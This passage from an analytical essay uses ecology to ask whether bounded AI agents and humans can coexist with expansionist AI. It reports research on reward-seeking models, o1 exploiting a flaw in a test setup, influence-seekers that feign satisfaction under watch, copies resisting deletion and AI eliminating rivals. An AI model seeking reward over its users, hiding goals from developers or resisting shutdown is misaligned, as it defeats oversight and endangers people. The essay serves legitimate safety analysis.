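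Discounting gives an agent less reason to care about the distant future. If it values each year 10 percent less than the year before, a galaxy it would reach in 1,000 years is worth about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ of a galaxy today. But to limit expansion, the discount has to outpace growth. If resources grow by 14 percent a year, as the IEA projects for data centers' electricity use, a unit invested now becomes 1.14 units next year, which are worth 0.9 × 1.14 = 1.03 units today. This agent would still rather expand than use what it has.

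A goal can also be limited to one place and period, such as keeping a greenhouse warm until December. An agent with this goal would gain nothing from a power plant that opened in January. But it might still cut off a neighbor's electricity in November to heat the greenhouse, so such limits rule out endless growth without preventing harm before the period ends.

### How growth could become a goal

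Even a well-designed limit might not last if a few agents lost it and outgrew the rest. Suppose 1 percent of a population values growth for its own sake and multiplies 10 percent faster than the rest in each generation. These agents would make up half the population after about 48 generations. If only one agent in a million did at the start, reaching half would take about 145 generations.

The *Price equation* from evolutionary biology separates two sources of such a change. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the same equation for reinforcement learning, a stage of training that makes a model's high-scoring answers more common:

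change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s) + E(ω × Δs)

Here s measures how strongly each member of a population shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which that member becomes more or less common. In training, the members are a model's possible answers. The covariance, Cov(ω, s), is positive if members with more of the trait spread faster. The last term is the average change within the members themselves, such as a shift in an agent's goals when someone redesigns it.

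Selection cannot spread a trait that no member of the population has, because the covariance between the trait and reproductive success is then zero. Error-corrected copying would therefore help bounded agents stay bounded. If one copy in a trillion came out valuing growth, a billion agents that each copied themselves once per generation would produce such a copy about once every 1,000 generations.

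But accurate copying protects a population only if it starts with no agents that value growth and nobody redesigns it. Companies redesign their models constantly. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that escapes into the woods with a small solar panel and bothers no one, which leads OpenAI to consider it a failure and build another. He also argues that training models on increasingly hard problems makes them increasingly tenacious. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 model faced a hacking exercise whose target program had failed to start. It exploited a flaw in the test setup to start the program and get the answer.

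A tenacious agent can still have a limited goal. Yudkowsky's other example, the chess program Stockfish, fights for every pawn but has nothing left to pursue after checkmate.

Training for tenacity could still spread a desire for growth if the two often occurred together. Soubki and colleagues showed that training can spread a trait it doesn't target. They trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that each came with a suggested answer, and rewarded only correct answers. When at least half of the suggestions in training were right, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. They did not test for a desire for growth, so we don't know whether it would spread in the same way.

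Selection doesn't always favor the most aggressive growth, either. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models a lineage of AI copies that all face the same situation in each generation, and selection in the model favors whatever makes the lineage grow most in the long run. An ambitious lineage that triples in good years and loses 80 percent in bad ones would shrink by 40 percent after one of each. A cautious lineage that grows by 20 percent in good years and 10 percent in bad ones would grow by 32 percent over the same two years. Selection would favor the cautious lineage, but that lineage is still expansionist rather than bounded.

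### Would competition remove maximizers too?

Fixed goals of any kind might be a handicap. One essay on the future of AI values argues that a competing agent must design better and better successors. A paperclip maximizer has to make sure that each one still wants paperclips, while an agent that is happy with any powerful successor can skip most of the checking. This argument answers the usual objection, the strategy-stealing assumption, which says that a patient agent can copy its competitors now and pursue its own goals later. The essay gives at least a 30 percent chance that competition will continue to shape AI values indefinitely.

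The difference need not be large. If checking lowered the maximizer's growth from 10 to 9.5 percent a year, its size relative to its rival would halve about every 150 years. The essay compares the less careful agents to countries whose colonies broke away. Some of those colonies became very influential, which spread their parent countries' influence too.

Too little stability is also a disadvantage, because an agent whose successors have nothing in common with it leaves no legacy. The essay therefore predicts that competition will favor moderate stability. It describes this as partly good news, because fanatical paperclip makers would lose, but offers a rough guess that a future run by the winners would be worth a tenth as much as one that humans controlled.

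Bounded agents would be at a disadvantage because they would also have to check that their successors stayed bounded. Agents that accepted almost any successor with more influence would win out. A bounded agent could avoid the checking by making only exact copies of itself, but then its technology would stop advancing. How serious this disadvantage is depends on how hard it is for an AI to verify another AI's goals, which nobody knows yet.

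### What training does to models' goals

Researchers have recently begun to measure whether reinforcement learning gives models broad goals of their own. A *reward-seeking* model tries to please whatever grades its work instead of doing what its users or developers want. Because the two aims usually lead to the same behavior, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests cases where they conflict. The researchers trained models on invented documents that taught each model that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers another, then observed which preference it followed.

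The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports results for versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. These versions often followed the grader, and later versions did so more than earlier ones. Models that the researchers had deliberately trained to cheat for reward also became much more sensitive to what they believed about the grader, which suggests that the test measures what it should.

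The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models and their training differ in many ways, so this doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

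Variety in training may partly explain the difference. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for why traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose 1,000 rounds of training are divided equally among several kinds of task, and each round makes a successful strategy 2 percent more common. A trick that works on only one kind of task gains only in that task's rounds, while reward-seeking gains in all of them. If reward-seeking starts a million times rarer than the trick, it is still about 50 times rarer at the end with two kinds of task, but about 55 times more common with ten. *Physics of RL* finds a similar pattern in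 a toy model, where enough variety in tasks lets reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at first.

However, *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* argues that a model trained on varied tasks might learn one general strategy, a separate strategy for each kind of task, or a series of strategies that keep replacing one another, depending partly on how easily it can tell the tasks apart.

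Reward-seeking is also different from wanting unlimited resources. The o3 experiments tested whom a model tries to please, not how much it wants. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* says the standard reward-seeker wants a high score on the current *episode*, the set of actions graded together. If an episode is one short task, the model's goal ends with the task, and it could be the kind of AI described in the first section, which needs few resources to be satisfied. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* adds that such models may be less likely to conspire across tasks, because each cares only about its own task.

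The danger grows with the length of the episode. A reward-seeker whose goal is a single score for a year's work has a year to gather power, and a reason to do so if that would raise its score. Longer projects could therefore make reward-seekers less bounded in practice without changing their goals.

Trying to remove reward-seeking could also make things worse. Reward-seekers are fairly easy to notice at first. For example, a developer could honestly offer a model control of its own training in a sealed environment and see whether it gives itself the maximum score. But Redwood Research warns that if developers train away everything they notice, they may be left with *influence-seekers*, which aim to keep shaping the AI's behavior and will give up reward now to do so. Of the goals that researchers think reinforcement learning might produce, this is among the closest to an expansionist's. A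 patient influence-seeker would also have good reason to look satisfied while developers were watching.

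## Where does the comparison with species break down?

AI agents differ from the species that ecologists study in several ways, some of which make coexistence more likely and others less likely. For example, developers who watch for influence-seeking also decide which models to keep and copy, whereas nobody makes that choice for wild plants and animals.

### Dogs and wolves

Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development resembles the breeding of domestic animals more than evolution in the wild. They are responding to Hendrycks, who reasoned that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection and will therefore tend to become selfish. Dogs also meet these conditions, because they vary, resemble their parents and leave different numbers of puppies. But breeders killed or isolated dogs that attacked people, and most breeds became meek, so whether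 selection produces selfishness depends on who is selecting and for what.

Biologists usually call a species domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this test, current AI systems are domesticated, since they fit the "breeder" scenario from the first section. Boudry and Friederich stress that domestication does not make them safe. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could do the same with AI.

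Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it matters little in biological theory. He also expects competition to weaken human control. Companies and governments would hand more and more decisions to AI agents and choose the most effective ones, which he thinks will tend to deceive and seek power. Boudry and Friederich respond that airlines also compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators insisted on it.

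The airline comparison is only partly reassuring. A plane crash is obvious and kills the airline's own customers, while an AI agent that quietly gathered resources might please its customers for years while harming other people. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI systems have far more uses than aircraft and are harder to understand, but they point out that farmers bred animals for thousands of years without knowing about genes.

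A selfish AI might also pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI must already be selfish to do this, so the pretence can't explain how selection made it selfish. That is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but an AI could still pick up a selfish goal in training and hide it.

In *The Selfish Machine*, a shorter version of the argument, Boudry (2025) notes that domestication has never fully removed the instinct for self-preservation. Cattle, for example, still struggle when people try to slaughter them. AI systems have no wild ancestors, so developers might be able to avoid creating that instinct.

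However, a docile species can still crowd out others. According to Boudry and Friederich, humans and their livestock make up more than 96 percent of the weight of the world's mammals. Cattle displaced wild mammals because people wanted more cattle, not because the cattle set out to do so. Similarly, modest goals would not stop AI agents from crowding out others if their owners kept starting more copies, as with the frugal agents discussed earlier. Domestication therefore protects bounded agents only if their owners' demands have a limit.

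Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems might well evolve the traits he fears if they "go feral", meaning that they copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computing power. But Boudry and Friederich think intelligent systems would probably plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. This would help bounded agents only if the plans included them.

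### Is a general AI a Darwinian demon?

A *Darwinian demon* is an imaginary organism that is the best at everything, including growing fast, living long and resisting enemies. It would drive all other species to extinction. *About Darwinian Demons, varying winners and lost losers in phytoplankton* describes 21 years of data on the plankton of Lake Constance, where species that were harder to eat grew more slowly. No species was very good at both growth and defence, or very bad at both. As grazing increased from spring to summer, better-defended species became more common.

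Trade-offs like this one are a main reason ecologists expect many species instead of one. *Why expect trade-offs in ecology and evolution?* (2011), a blog post from the ecology journal Oikos, lists several causes of trade-offs. The last column of the table, which applies these causes to AI, is an inference.

| Cause of the trade-off | In organisms | In AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Limited supplies | Energy used to build a shell can't be used to reproduce | A chip can't do two jobs at full speed, but it can switch between them almost at once |
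| Side effects | A mutation that improves one function often harms another | Training in one skill can harm another, but a developer can keep both versions |
| Disuse | Cave fish lose their eyes | A stored skill does not decay |
| Physics | Working faster wastes more energy | The same is true of chips |

AI agents therefore face real trade-offs in energy and hardware, but much weaker ones in skills.

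Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, expect specialists to be more skilled as well. They argue that a system that uses a fixed amount of energy on a few tasks will outperform one that divides it among many. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no single learning method works best for every problem. They doubt that an AI built to fold both proteins and laundry would fold proteins as well as a specialist.

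The theorem is weak support because it covers every conceivable problem, including a vast number with no pattern to learn. The argument about energy is better, but it compares systems with equal resources. Suppose ten specialists each use 100 units of computing power on one task. A generalist with 100 units can use only ten on each task and may lose at all of them, but a generalist with 1,000 units can match every specialist. Goldfeder and colleagues also accept that a general system might keep up by containing specialized parts and using whichever one a task requires, which would make it look much like a demon to its competitors.

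Goldfeder and colleagues argue that, with realistic limits, people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They are replying to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk, who say that human brains are general because they could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues may be right, but an expansionist agent only has to beat its rivals at the tasks that bring in resources, not solve all possible problems.

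Test results so far show little sign of strong trade-offs between skills. *Benchmark correlations*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares how different tests rank AI models, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The median is 0.73, and it is still 0.68 for tests from different fields, such as mathematics and coding. But Epoch AI warns that newer models beat older ones at almost everything, which pushes these figures up. Large budgets can also hide trade-offs, just as people with big houses tend to have expensive cars even though they can't spend the same dollar on both.

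Models may be becoming more specialized. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that a single general factor explained 92 percent of the variation in scores on four tests among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64 percent among models released after reasoning models arrived in late 2024. These groups contained only eight and four models respectively, so the change could be due to chance. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also finds one large general component, plus a much smaller one that separates models good at working as agents from models good at vision and mathematics.

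In *Economy of Minds* (2026), a generalist failed to take over a simulated market of AI agents. Each revision made its instructions longer and more cautious, while the specialists' instructions became more precise. This is an advantage for specialists, but one owner could run all of them.

Distance also forces some division of labor, but this need not leave room for other AIs. Light takes between 3 and 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, so an expansionist AI on Earth could not steer a machine there from moment to moment. It would need a copy on Mars, which could have the same skills and goals as the original.

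A general AI would still have limits, because it would need energy and suitable machines. But bounded agents can't rely on being better than it at something, especially if it has far more computing power than they do.

### Niches that software can enter overnight

A species may need thousands of generations to adapt to a new food, while an AI agent can load the software for a new trade in minutes. In the earlier example of 60 programmers and 40 translators, each trade had its own income, which protected whichever type was rare. If every programmer could start translating as soon as it paid better, the translators would have no niche of their own. The competition coefficients in the ecological equations would then change whenever an agent saw a better opportunity.

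In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a collection of mostly 2008 blog posts, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about whether one AI could leave all the others behind. Hanson listed factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead. One is *niche density*. If each competitor can adapt to a different niche, they may all survive. Yudkowsky accepted the factors Hanson had first listed and suggested more. For instance, he thought successful competitors were more likely to produce a family of types if they divided and diverged.

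Yudkowsky put most weight on how quickly a competitor's output helps it to improve itself. An AI that designs better AI can use the result to design the next version, while a company that makes better lawnmowers can't use them to design the next model. Such an AI might then enter new niches faster than its rivals could find them (this is an inference).

Hanson replied mainly that people copy one another's inventions, whereas useful genes rarely cross from one species to another. Chimpanzees could not acquire the improvements in human brains, but copying limits how far a human inventor can get ahead. Suppose a leading AI improves by 10 percent a month. If its rivals can copy everything it knows after three months, its lead never exceeds 33 percent. If they can copy nothing and improve by 5 percent a month, an AI that started level with them is about 16 times as capable as they are after five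 years.

Yudkowsky answered that even if AI systems shared their improvements, a human could not install a better brain. Copying improvements might therefore keep bounded AI agents competitive while humans fell behind. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions, concludes that Hanson probably did a little better. But it covers predictions about the period before superintelligence, so it can't show who is right about what happens afterward.

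Having many niches also doesn't guarantee that many lineages will survive. Hanson notes that our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other on Earth. Its descendants then split into millions of species. An AI lineage might similarly eliminate its rivals and then fill all the niches with its own copies.

### Copies that act as one

In the ecological equations, a population consists of separate individuals that compete with one another. This benefits bounded agents, because expansionists can't exclude them if each expansionist hinders other expansionists more than it hinders bounded agents. Copies of one AI might share memories and goals, and so avoid many of these conflicts.

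In the original worked example, the expansionists had a carrying capacity of 400 and the bounded agents survived. Suppose the expansionists were wasting a fifth of their resources fighting one another. If they stopped, their capacity would rise to 500, the point at which the bounded agents disappear.

Acting as one also has disadvantages for an expansionist. Attackers can exploit a weakness that all the copies share, as *The Clone Game* showed. A single agent may also be easier to make agreements with. If 200 separate lineages each have a 1 percent chance of breaking a treaty in a given year, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one will. A single agent that controls all the copies might have only a 1 percent chance, although its breach could do much more damage.

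AI agents might also merge, which species almost never do. If a bounded agent merged with an expansionist and the new agent kept both sets of goals, it would usually be an expansionist. The bounded agent's goals might still be met even though that agent no longer existed separately, and the equations can't describe that outcome.

### Rivals that can see what is coming

Plants respond to shortages only once they occur, but an AI agent could see one coming. The researcher Carl Shulman explored this in a guest post for the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, using uploads as an example. Millions of copies of a programmer called Alice live on rented servers. When a new programming language comes into use, copies of another upload, Bob, offer to do the work for less. The Alices know they will soon be unable to pay rent and that their landlord will then delete them. Shulman doubts they would accept this peacefully.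 They might turn to politics or violence, and other uploads that expected the same fate might join them.

Agents that foresee a conflict could also bargain. In the first worked example, lowering the expansionists' capacity from 400 to 300 would reduce their numbers by 111 units and raise the bounded agents' from 22 to 44. That would keep a bounded agent that needed 30 units from failing. The expansionists might agree if they received something worth more to them than the 111 units, such as reliable electricity from power plants that humans control.

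Bargaining also changes the earlier finding that an agent's restraint protects only its competitor. That finding depends on each side's restraint being fixed. Agents that plan can choose to hold back only as long as the other side does, and their restraint then protects them too.

But an agent that plans can also decide to finish off a rival. When bounded agents are rare in the worked example, they grow at a fifth of their normal rate, or 2 percent a year if the normal rate is 10 percent. Ecologists would say they can recover, but if the expansionists deliberately destroyed 3 percent of them every year, the bounded agents would die out. Competing plants don't hunt down the last survivors of another species, but humans can. Health workers eradicated smallpox by tracing the remaining cases and vaccinating the people around them.

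Foresight therefore helps bounded agents while they can still offer something of value or do serious damage. Once they can do neither, foresight mainly helps the expansionists.

### Copying, borrowing and restarting

DNA copying is very accurate. Boudry and Friederich cite at most about one mutation per 10 billion letters copied, or roughly one for every three copies of a 3-billion-letter genome. Computers can copy even more accurately. As the previous section explained, accurate copying slows the appearance of new goals but doesn't stop existing ones from spreading.

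Boudry and Friederich add that developers borrow ideas from one another, so AI lineages mix far more than most animal lineages. This weakens natural selection, because a useful feature can spread without the lineage that developed it taking over. For example, a bounded agent could adopt an expansionist's more efficient software while keeping its own goals. That would be harder if the improvement were part of a trained model, since anyone who copied the model might copy its goals too (this is an inference).

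Unlike humans, a bounded AI agent that died out could also return from a stored file, if somebody were willing to give it a computer.

### Which way each difference pushes

The table shows what these differences mean for bounded agents. These judgments are inferences, and several depend on who has more power.

| How AI agents differ from wild species | Pushes towards | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
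| People choose which systems to copy | Coexistence | The owners may themselves want unlimited growth |
| Skills involve few trade-offs | Exclusion | Energy and hardware still involve them |
| Software can enter a new niche at once | Exclusion | Bounded AI agents can also move to new niches |
| Improvements spread between lineages | Coexistence among AI agents | Humans can't install most of them |
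| Copies can act as one | Exclusion | One agent may be easier to bargain with |
| Agents can merge | Exclusion | The bounded agent's goals may still be met |
| Agents can plan | Coexistence while bounded agents have bargaining power, exclusion afterward | A strong expansionist may still care slightly about them |
| Copying is nearly exact | Coexistence | Expansionists that already exist can still spread |
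| A stored agent can return | Coexistence for AI agents | Somebody has to restart it |

The differences that favor coexistence help humans less than they help bounded AI agents, because humans can't copy themselves, borrow most improvements or restart from a file. Humans' main advantages are that they still choose which AI systems to copy and have things to bargain with, but they could lose both.

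### Which ecological results survive

As with species, bounded AI agents depend mainly on what limits the expansionists. This is because, among AI agents as among plants, two users can't consume the same unit of energy, and an expansionist doesn't choose to stop growing just because it has enough. With AI, the limit could also be a law, a treaty or an owner's decision. Even then, bounded agents must be able to live on whatever the expansionists leave, as Tilman's theory implies.

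Rapid turnover should still favor fast growers, but shutting down a copy of an AI agent, unlike killing an organism, makes little difference if its owner can restart it on the same chips. If the chips instead go to whoever claims them first, each shutdown gives a fast grower another chance to expand.

Results that depend on fixed abilities are much less reliable. A competition coefficient measured now is a poor predictor of how agents will compete later, because they could learn each other's work. The colonization–competition trade-off offers little protection against an AI that both spreads quickly and wins locally. Levin's rule can limit how many types coexist at a stable equilibrium, but we can't infer from it how many different goals will survive, because one agent can run many types.

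The standard test of coexistence, whether a population recovers when rare, is also weaker for AI agents. It would show whether bounded agents could survive ordinary competition for resources, but a rival that saw them recovering might decide to stop them.
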